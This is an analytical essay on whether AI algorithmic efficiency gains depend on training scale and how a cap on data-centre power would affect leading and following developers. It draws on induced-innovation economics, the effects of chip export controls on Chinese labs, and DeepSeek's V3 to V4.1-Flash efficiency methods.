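*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. It classes the transformer as compute-dependent and, from published results, estimates its gain at 20- to 50-fold. The compute-independent methods it reviews each gave less than a twofold gain.

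They then tried some of the methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a figure above 1 means the method reached the target loss with less compute than the unmodified model, and a figure below 1 means it needed more.

| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
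| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention, a faster way to do the same calculation | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as expected, but even there they only matched the unmodified version, so the experiment never reached a scale at which they helped. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods nearly halved from the smaller model to the larger. If that pattern is real, those methods help small developers most. But the researchers stopped each run at 50,000 steps, whereas the full-size version of the model needs about 600,000, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

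One critic of an early version objected that multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, not to reduce loss. The experiments didn't test running costs. A similar objection applies to sparse attention, whose main benefit is in handling very long texts.

The critic also argued that developers can find the most valuable methods without large budgets. The papers that introduced the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all used runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a few hours. Even a gain that grows with scale can be predictable from small runs. OpenAI, for example, forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

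Davidson had made a similar argument. Josephson (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, replied in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get. Small tests can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

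The critic is more convincing about who can invent new methods, at least for the three examples. But being able to invent a method doesn't help a small developer much in using it. A researcher with one chip may discover a method that saves 10% on that chip but lets a leader do four times as much. Sanderson and colleagues add that leaders may even find more of the compute-independent methods, because they have the compute to test far more ideas.

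### Gains from better data

Better training data may be the largest source of progress available to small developers. In September 2026, researchers published an experiment that separated the effect of better data from the effect of changes to the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly documented way of building and training a model and one public dataset. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages popular on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered for quality by a trained classifier.

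The researchers trained combinations of these with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They used benchmark scores because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of data improvements cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of model improvements cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Changing both gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, about three times as much, so the two sets of improvements evidently overlap, much as the MIT group found for changes to the model. Even so, 15-fold is a substantial gain at a budget that a student could afford. Anyone can download a public dataset that a company has already paid to filter and use it with an existing model design.

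The advantage of data changes over model changes may not hold for large models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for good text, while a large model has room for more of both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times, which can work worse than using more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until no filtering was best.

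If filtering generally works this way, it narrows the gap between large and small developers, which is the opposite of what scale-dependent improvements do. But the experiment didn't cover other ways leaders can improve their data, such as paying experts to write it or generating it with their own models. The public datasets were also mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much better they can get.

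The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a newer and more varied dataset than OpenWebText, did worse in the experiment, probably because training on scientific papers, legal opinions and program code does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The datasets might have ranked differently on a programming test.

Model changes may also look unimportant at 10¹⁹ FLOP because they mainly helped to keep very large training runs from breaking down, the researchers suggest. Developers who will never attempt such a run don't get that benefit.

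### How much the rate depends on growing compute

Scale dependence also affects how quickly leaders would progress under a cap. Forethought uses an earlier version of the MIT results, in which efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 while training compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

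Davidson thinks this overstates the problem for estimates made inside AI companies, because the companies probably measure their progress every few months. If a company compares a new method with the previous one soon after discovering it, the new method has had little time to benefit from larger training runs. The MIT group, by contrast, compared modern transformers with a design from before 2017, so its figures include the effect of years of growth in compute.

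Davidson's illustration of how a company might measure its progress gave a gain of about threefold on a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To find out what the new methods would be worth with frozen compute, the company could apply them to a run of the previous year's size, 10²⁵ FLOP, where the gain might be 2.5-fold. A leader under a cap would then still make rapid progress. (Davidson made the numbers up, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.)

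This is less reassuring for a follower. In the illustration, a threefold difference in compute lowers the gain from about 3 to 2.5. If the gain kept falling at that rate, it would almost disappear at 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the leader's original budget. The real decline may be much gentler, but the correction could still be large for a developer that never had much compute, even though it is small for a leader whose compute stops growing.

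Followers trying to reproduce a frontier model need a large training run, so they get most of the benefit of scale-dependent methods, while people who want a modest model get less. In Davidson's first example, one new method lets a developer match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 3.5-fold saving. As further methods shrink the run, each one saves a little less, so the compute needed for that capability falls more slowly.

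### What a cap would change

Without a power cap, a leader gains more from methods it already has as its training compute grows. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year, as frontier training has since 2020, and the gain in Davidson's first example keeps rising at the same rate beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. A method that gives a 4-fold gain today would then give a nearly 10-fold gain after five years. Under a power cap, better chips would still raise the leader's compute 1.4-fold a year, but the same method would give only about a 4.8-fold gain after five years.

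As their compute grows, followers that the cap doesn't limit can gain more from methods that leaders have already found. A developer that starts at 10²³ FLOP and increases its compute fivefold a year reaches 10²⁵ in just under three years. If it knows the method, its gain from using it rises from 2.4-fold to 4-fold over that time. Scale-dependent methods helped the leader pull ahead while its compute was growing. Once that growth stops, they help followers catch up.

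If the cap applies to everyone, however, the follower's compute also grows only 1.4-fold a year, and after five years the method gives it a 2.9-fold gain, compared with 4.8-fold for the leader. Each new scale-dependent method also helps the follower less. Smaller developers would lose both compute and the chance to grow into the methods that work best at scale.

One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought also concludes that if most of that fall came from larger runs, a limit on training compute would work for longer than assumed, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Holding back algorithms while compute keeps growing would be harder, because even a badly built transformer easily beats an LSTM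 in a large enough run.

The slowdown isn't certain, since the methods that work best at today's scale may be more numerous or more powerful than those of the past. Developers might also change what they look for. Sanderson and colleagues expect researchers who can't get more compute to focus on methods that help at any scale, and small developers would benefit most from those.

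## Whether electricity scarcity speeds up efficiency research

A power cap might push developers to work harder on efficiency, and the extra gains could make up for some of the compute growth the cap prevents. Economists call this induced innovation. The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input such as labour or fuel becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

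There is good evidence that energy scarcity speeds up research into energy efficiency. It is less clear that scarcity makes technology improve faster overall. AI research has an additional problem, because its experiments use the same compute that the research is meant to save.

### What inventors did when energy became expensive

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) studied US patents from 1970 to 1994, which include the oil crises of the 1970s. Solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003), which reviews this work, gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354 for 11 energy technologies. A 10% rise in energy prices therefore eventually raises energy patenting, as a share of all patenting, by about 3.5%, and a doubling of prices raises it by 28%. More than half of the effect comes within five years.

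Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Later inventors were less likely to cite new energy patents, which suggests that each round of inventions left less to build on.

Popp attributes only about a third of the change in energy use after a price change to induced innovation, and the rest to companies using less energy and more of other inputs. A developer under a power cap could similarly replace its old chips with more efficient ones, which requires money but no new research.

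Patents are a better measure of research effort than of how fast a technology improves. In 1999, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied actual products, including air conditioners, and found that energy prices changed the direction of innovation but had little effect on its overall rate. According to *Fueling the innovative process*, a study of oil prices and car patents, the three researchers found that higher prices mainly brought to market efficient models that were already feasible.

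### When scarcity speeds up progress and when it slows it

In *Directed Technical Change*, the economist Daron Acemoglu works out when each of these results should occur. A price effect encourages inventions that save scarce inputs, because those inputs are expensive. An opposing market size effect encourages inventions that use abundant inputs, because those inventions have more potential users. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace another.

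Both forces affect the kind of technology that people develop. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2009) asks whether scarcity also produces more advanced technology. In his model, it does if better technology makes an extra unit of the scarce input less valuable, as when a machine takes over a worker's tasks. Scarcity slows progress if better technology makes an extra unit more valuable, which most standard models of economic growth assume.

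A better algorithm could raise or lower the value of compute, depending on what a developer wants. Let C be training compute and A algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute is A × C.

- **Lower loss.** In the scaling law from *Meek Models*, reducible loss is proportional to (A × C)^−0.155. If a developer values every reduction in loss equally, halving C raises the benefit of a small percentage improvement in A by 11%, because there is more loss left to remove. Scarcity then encourages efficiency research.
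- **Longer tasks.** Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can complete is proportional to (A × C)^0.454. If a developer values every extra hour equally, halving C cuts the benefit of the same improvement by 27%. Scarcity then discourages the research.

A company that wants an adequate chatbot for less money is closer to the first case, while a leader competing to automate long projects is closer to the second. Scale-dependent methods also favour the second case, because they are less useful to a developer with less compute.

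### Expensive power and scarce compute

A higher electricity price alone would do very little to speed up efficiency research, because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. In Epoch AI's model, a typical US data centre with a gigawatt of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including the annual share of construction and chip costs. The model's assumptions imply that electricity is about 7% of this. If the price of electricity doubled and Popp's elasticity applied to compute, efficiency research would increase by 2.4%.

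A power cap limits the quantity of compute. When a developer can't add more power at any price, an hour on its existing chips is worth whatever the developer could earn or learn from it, which may be far more than the hour costs to provide.

In the earlier example of a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute, a cap on everyone delays the follower unless algorithms improve about 8.6-fold a year instead of sixfold, assuming that chips keep getting 40% more efficient a year. By a rough calculation, the value of compute would have to rise by about two-thirds to produce this speedup, which is 20% on a log scale, if progress is proportional to research effort and Popp's elasticity applies. A rise of that size seems possible, since the industry's compute would have grown severalfold every year without the cap.

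But the calculation overstates how much a power cap would speed up efficiency research. It ignores the years inventors took to respond to energy prices, and it assumes researchers would be just as productive with less compute than they would have without the cap.

### Developers that already want more compute

The incentive to save compute is already very strong. At a site like the one in Epoch AI's model, a 10% gain in efficiency is worth about $850 million a year, enough to pay for a large research team. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) cites a 75% cost reduction for DeepSeek's V4 as an example of what this incentive achieves. If a leading developer already tries every promising idea it has, a larger reward won't produce many more ideas.

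The incentive to improve efficiency could still grow somewhat. Epoch AI finds that frontier developers probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share. A leader that is short of compute today can expect to have much more in a year, so it may reasonably accept a wasteful method if fixing it would delay a model by three months. It would have more reason to fix the method if its compute were frozen.

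A power cap could also move people into efficiency research. Keeping a very large training run stable takes skilled engineers, and some of them could switch if the runs stopped growing. That would help, but probably only temporarily, because after they had dealt with the obvious waste, they would face the same diminishing returns as the energy inventors of the 1970s.

### How much compute the research itself needs

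Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining. All of them went into DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3, or the earlier models on which these two were based. For each improvement, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

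The experiments were often small, as they were for the transformer. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and didn't require training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. The tests of ZeRO, a way to divide a large model's training between many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then estimated how many of the improvements would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight or fewer H100s. Eight H100s draw about 14 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

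This is fairly strong evidence that a leader with a fixed power supply could still invent new methods, but weaker evidence about how many it would invent. The figures include only published experiments, so they miss failed ideas and much of the later testing at scale. They also leave out reinforcement learning and everything that closed developers have kept secret.

The compute behind a typical improvement has also grown, rising 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) among improvements that needed a significant number of operations. If the trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. That would take only 1.7 megawatts, so a gigawatt site could run hundreds of these projects at once. But if better chips raised a developer's compute by only 1.4-fold a year, the number of projects it could run would halve about every 14 months.

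Researchers could respond to that decline by changing how they work. Experiments have grown partly because researchers had more hardware to use, and Barnett expects that under scarcity they would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones earlier. They might also look for improvements that need less compute to develop and are more useful for small models. Such improvements would help followers even if overall progress slowed.

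### A model in which progress depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues are more pessimistic. They model algorithmic progress with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute available for experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiment compute stops growing, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly. A one-time increase in research effort raises A without raising its long-run growth rate, much as high energy prices produced a brief burst of patents.

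The model forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The scenario uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Agents that complete one-month tasks half the time then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continues. Agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend implies. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. In a version where extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

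OpenAI's compute keeps growing throughout this scenario, so a power cap could have a larger effect. An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the model. With the paper's estimates for OpenAI and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, slowing the growth of experiment compute from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year would eventually cut the rate of algorithmic progress by 45% on a log scale, for example from sixfold a year to about 2.7-fold. The follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would then need about three and a half years to reach the leader's present level, compared with 1.85 years without a cap.

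Induced innovation would have to make up for this loss before it could speed up progress, which means progress under the cap would have to be more than twice as fast as the model predicts. At Popp's elasticity, the value of compute would have to rise roughly ninefold for that to happen, rather than by two-thirds as in the earlier calculation.

The evidence behind the model is limited. Time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did many other things, including the number of researchers. The authors tested one part of the model on two families of open-weight models and call the results broadly consistent with it but not decisive. Their main model also assumes that labour isn't the bottleneck, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing the research. METR considers this use of AI the main cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. But automated researchers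 also need compute, so a power cap would limit how many a developer could run.

A general cap would more likely slow efficiency research than speed it up. Barnett's results suggest the slowdown could be much milder than Whitfill and colleagues predict, but neither paper gives a reason to expect the large acceleration that followers would need.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The closest thing to a real test is the effect of US export controls on Chinese AI developers. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the US share of the world's computing power at 74%.

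Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that the shortage led Chinese developers to use less compute-intensive forms of attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of text to all the others. Ordinary attention requires a great deal of compute for long texts. Burke credits Chinese developers with cutting the complexity of the calculation tenfold by concentrating on the most relevant tokens, and says American developers initially just used more compute. Similarly, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used software to make up for the limited bandwidth of the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

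These accounts fit Hicks's idea well, because the developers found ways to use less of the particular resource they were short of. They also suggest that a power cap would lead to different inventions. A developer short of bandwidth tries to move less data between chips, whereas one short of electricity would care more about the energy each operation takes.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a wider shift in research by searching the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for work on saving compute, such as compressing models, training them more efficiently and running them on phones. They then compared the gap between the number of Chinese and American contributions in each quarter with the gap just before the first controls. China's output of this work rose relative to America's, especially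 on compression, fine-tuning with less compute and more efficient inference.

This doesn't establish that Chinese researchers turned towards efficiency, because the comparison uses the number of efficiency papers, not their share of all AI research. If China went from 1,000 to 2,000 efficiency papers and the United States from 1,000 to 1,500, China would gain 500 on this measure even if efficiency's share of each country's AI research hadn't changed. Jin and colleagues themselves find that Chinese AI research grew sharply relative to American research. Their data also start less than a year before the controls, too late to show whether the rise had already begun.

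They found a faster response among programmers. In the weeks around four US policy announcements, copying of language-model software on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they associated with China, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. But they could only roughly assign developers to countries, using the time of day. The measure also captures interest in open models, which developers may want because they fear losing access to American ones. DeepSeek's release of V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 announcement would have increased interest anyway.

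Other explanations for the efficiency of Chinese models are just as hard to rule out:

- **Copying.** In September 2026, US agencies including the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. They alleged that this let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If they are true, some of the apparent efficiency came from compute that American developers had paid for.
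- **Chips from elsewhere.** The controls leave users who aren't under sanctions free to rent chips in data centres outside China, and some companies may have used smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their hardware, so outsiders can't easily measure how scarce compute really was.
- **Talent.** According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Chinese developers might have found efficient methods with any amount of compute.

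The controls also cover the whole country, so there is no comparison group to show what its developers would have done without them. American developers are an imperfect substitute, and their record doesn't clearly support the scarcity explanation. They have kept finding large efficiency gains despite having far more compute, and one of Anthropic's co-founders believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents, but the study concerns chips, and more spending and patents don't necessarily mean faster progress.

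The Chinese case shows that developers can produce efficient methods despite a substantial shortage of advanced chips. Whether the shortage made them produce more remains uncertain. These developers were behind the leaders and published much of what they found. If a power cap led a leading developer to the same discoveries, that developer might keep them secret, and they would spread more slowly.

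### How developers have responded to power shortages

So far, the clearest responses to power shortages have been efforts to get more electricity. Ostrovsky describes how xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. A company with idle chips has a strong reason to pay for generators before it redesigns its training methods.

Local power shortages have also encouraged research into training one model at several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains the simplest method, in which each site processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then combine their results before updating the model. Training this way lets a developer use more power in total, but it doesn't reduce the compute a model needs.

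A legal limit on a developer's total electricity use would rule out both responses. The developer would then have to save compute, buy better chips or do less, so its behaviour under a local shortage is a poor guide to how hard it would work on efficiency under such a limit.

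## What DeepSeek's efficient models show

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the methods and weights of a series of unusually cheap models, and both sides of the argument about efficiency cite them. Those who expect capabilities to spread quickly point out that a company short of advanced chips built models nearly as good as the best American ones, then published its work for free. Those who expect the largest developers to stay ahead reply that DeepSeek had far more chips than its best-known training run used, and that richer companies can adopt the same methods.

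Published methods help leaders and followers in proportion to their compute, while published weights give both something closer to a fixed boost, which is worth far more to a follower.

### How V3 saves compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of the model's efficiency comes from its mixture-of-experts design. In most of V3's layers, a router picks 8 of 256 small networks, called experts, to process each token, and another expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

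Without correction, the router could send most tokens to a few experts while the chips that hold the others sat idle. Developers usually prevent this by penalising uneven use during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead relies mainly on adjusting each expert's chance of selection, lowering it when the expert receives too many tokens and raising it when it receives too few.

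Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly

6 × 37 × 10⁹ parameters × 14.8 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much computation. The computation estimate leaves out part of the attention calculation, so the true amount is somewhat higher. Mixture-of-experts doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold every expert.

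Latent attention saves a different kind of memory, the key-value cache, which is the record a model keeps of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again as it writes. Standard attention with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 compresses these into 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct what it needs, and stores 64 more for the token's position, a 57-fold saving. But many developers already used a simpler method that stores 2,048 numbers in a common version, and V3 stores only 3.6 times fewer than that.

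DeepSeek also did most of V3's training calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can make the values around it lose most of their precision. To limit the errors, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups and added up intermediate results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit training.

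The H800's limited bandwidth also slowed communication between chips. Moving data between experts took about as long as the calculations, so DeepSeek's engineers ran the two at the same time. This tied up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip.

V3's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, which works out at 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. That is about 35% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit format, an ordinary level of utilisation, so V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed fewer operations.

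### What the $5.6 million covers

The full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, including 119,000 to extend the length of text it can handle and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost at $5.576 million.

Josephson compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose final run took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. At the same $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much. Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, because it isn't a mixture-of-experts model and uses all of its parameters every time. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, mixture-of-experts could explain nearly all of the cost difference, with 8-bit arithmetic perhaps making up for DeepSeek's weaker chips.

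The cheaper model, V3, beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, which compared the two before the later stages of their training. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, V3 scored 61.6% and Llama scored 49.0%. Llama was very slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, with a loss of 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548.

DeepSeek said the $5.6 million for training V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Heim and Huang wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025 that it also omits staff, data and infrastructure costs. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, to write some of V3's training examples. The published costs do not list the training of that model, or the American models whose outputs US agencies accuse DeepSeek of using.

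The technical report allows a rough estimate of one missing item, the cost of test runs. DeepSeek trained eight models, with either 16 billion or 229 billion parameters, to test two of V3's methods. By the six-operations rule, these runs took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the final run's compute, and would have cost nearly $600,000 at V3's speed and price. This estimate covers only some of the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish.

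DeepSeek's hardware also cost far more than the final run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but Amodei cites reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had.

The difference matters a lot under a power cap. If an H800 draws as much power as an H100, then with cooling and other overheads included, V3's final training run needed about 3.6 megawatts, while 50,000 H800s would need nearly 90. A 20-megawatt cap would have allowed the final run but removed most of the computing DeepSeek could use for research and serving customers.

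### Ahead of the trend or on it

Nvidia's share price fell 17% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Amodei replied that V3 was "on-trend at best". He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for what he called "a few $10M's".

Amodei argued that if the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to a twofold difference in compute, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost about eight times less. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 was ahead of the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei knew what Sonnet cost but didn't publish the figure.

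Outsiders can't check that part of the argument, but later estimates of the trend make V3 look less exceptional. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the trend at sixfold a year. At that rate, a year's progress combined with a twofold difference in quality would make a 12-fold saving normal.

V3 does look well ahead of the trend when compared with Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama is reputed to be inefficient, so the comparison is weak evidence of how V3 compared with the most efficient models at closed companies. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3. Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it should fall only about 2.6-fold in five months, and V3 took 11 times fewer chip-hours than Llama.

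V3's main ideas also predated it. Google had used mixture-of-experts for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral released a language model built this way about a year before V3, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out. DeepSeek had tried out latent attention and its own version of mixture-of-experts in V2. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes the company's success to clever hardware purchases, in-house expertise and many incremental improvements rather than a single breakthrough.

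DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not claim to be ahead. Heim and Huang quote him as saying that it took twice the computing power to get the same results, and that a gap in data efficiency doubled this again, to four times as much. He said the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

V3 was most likely close to the trend for the best developers and well ahead of other open-weight models. The comparison with open-weight models matters more for the spread of capabilities, since most followers had no access to the methods of closed companies.

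### From R1 to V4.1-Flash

R1 has the same architecture as V3, but DeepSeek added reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering and thought it had probably been very cheap to produce once V3 existed. To build a similar model, a company needed a strong pretrained model to start from, and DeepSeek had made one available to everyone by publishing V3's weights.

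DeepSeek next greatly reduced the compute its models need to process long texts. Ordinary attention needs about a hundred times as many comparisons for a text ten times as long. V3.2, released in December 2025, uses sparse attention. A small indexer, which takes little compute, scores the earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones.

V4, released in April 2026, compresses the text first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two methods, which alternate between layers:

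- **Compressed sparse attention** merges every 4 tokens into one entry. A text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries, of which the larger model, V4-Pro, selects 1,024 to read.
- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry. The same text becomes about 7,800 entries, and the model reads them all.

Each layer also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text tends to matter most. The indexer still scores all 250,000 entries, but it uses 4-bit numbers.

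V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, uses less compute to read a token than to write one. According to the software company Helix, 20 of its 40 layers process the input and the other 20 produce the output. The model activates 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token (DeepSeek, 2026). This suits AI agents, which reread long records of their work and write relatively little.

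The table shows how much these changes save on a text of a million tokens. The percentages come from DeepSeek's V4 report. Most of the memory figures come from *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, on the anonymous blog insufferable.dev (2026), and they agree with the ratios DeepSeek reports.

| Model | Released | Compute per new token, relative to V3.2 | Stored context (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 100% | 48 |
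| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 27% | about 5 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 10% | 3.5 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | not given | 0.89 |

V4.1-Flash can hold 54 such texts in the memory that V3.2 needs for one. The savings are much smaller for short texts, where attention is a minor part of the work. V4-Pro probably needs more compute than V3.2 for short texts, because it uses more parameters for each token. V4-Pro's accuracy at finding details in a text declines visibly beyond 128,000 tokens.

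Prices have also fallen. Willison (2026) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* that an updated V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens in July 2026. Forkast puts the price of rereading a million tokens of stored context at $0.003 for V4.1-Flash outside peak hours, compared with $0.022 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak times, when the reduction is less than fourfold.

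DeepSeek considers V4.1-Flash better than the larger V4-Pro, which it is retiring. V4.1-Flash remains well behind the frontier, scoring 31.2 on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 compared with 57.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

Better software doesn't always reduce the power a chip needs. For V4, DeepSeek combined calculation and communication so tightly that chips used their processors, memory and network connections heavily at the same time. It found that power limits then became a major constraint on the chips' speed, and asked manufacturers to leave more headroom. A developer under a power cap would still get more work out of each chip this way, but might have to run fewer chips at once.

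### What followers gained

V4.1-Flash's licence lets anyone download, modify and run it (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*). Other developers have made use of such releases very quickly. vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, added support for V4 when it came out. LMSYS (2026), which develops similar software, had V4.1-Flash's new memory methods working on the day of its release. In a check of 28 responses, one of these methods gave the same output as the standard setup.

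Some groups have done more than run the models. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes new models, called Chimera, built from DeepSeek's published V3-family weights. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) adapts a technique in which the system drafts several possible continuations and the model checks them together. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), another group tested a different way of choosing which text V4-Flash reads, using only two Nvidia B200 chips.

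The value of released weights depends on how much compute a developer already has. Suppose a leader has 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower has 10²³. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If both could add this to their own compute, the leader's total would rise by 3% and the follower's would rise 34-fold, so the leader's advantage would fall from 1,000 times to about 30. In practice, the follower wouldn't get the full benefit of that compute, because it has to build on V3 as it is and can't redo its training. But the leader probably gains nothing, since it already has a better model.

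Followers get less from the methods. Josephson argues that the most important ones in V3 work best at scale, which fits the evidence that the benefit of mixture-of-experts grows with compute. But some also help smaller models. DeepSeek tested training models to predict the next two tokens instead of one. On a programming test, this raised a 16-billion-parameter model's score from 20.7% to 26.8% and a 229-billion-parameter model's from 44.5% to 53.7%. The same feature can make the finished V3 write 1.8 times as fast, because its prediction of the second token is right 85–90% of the time.

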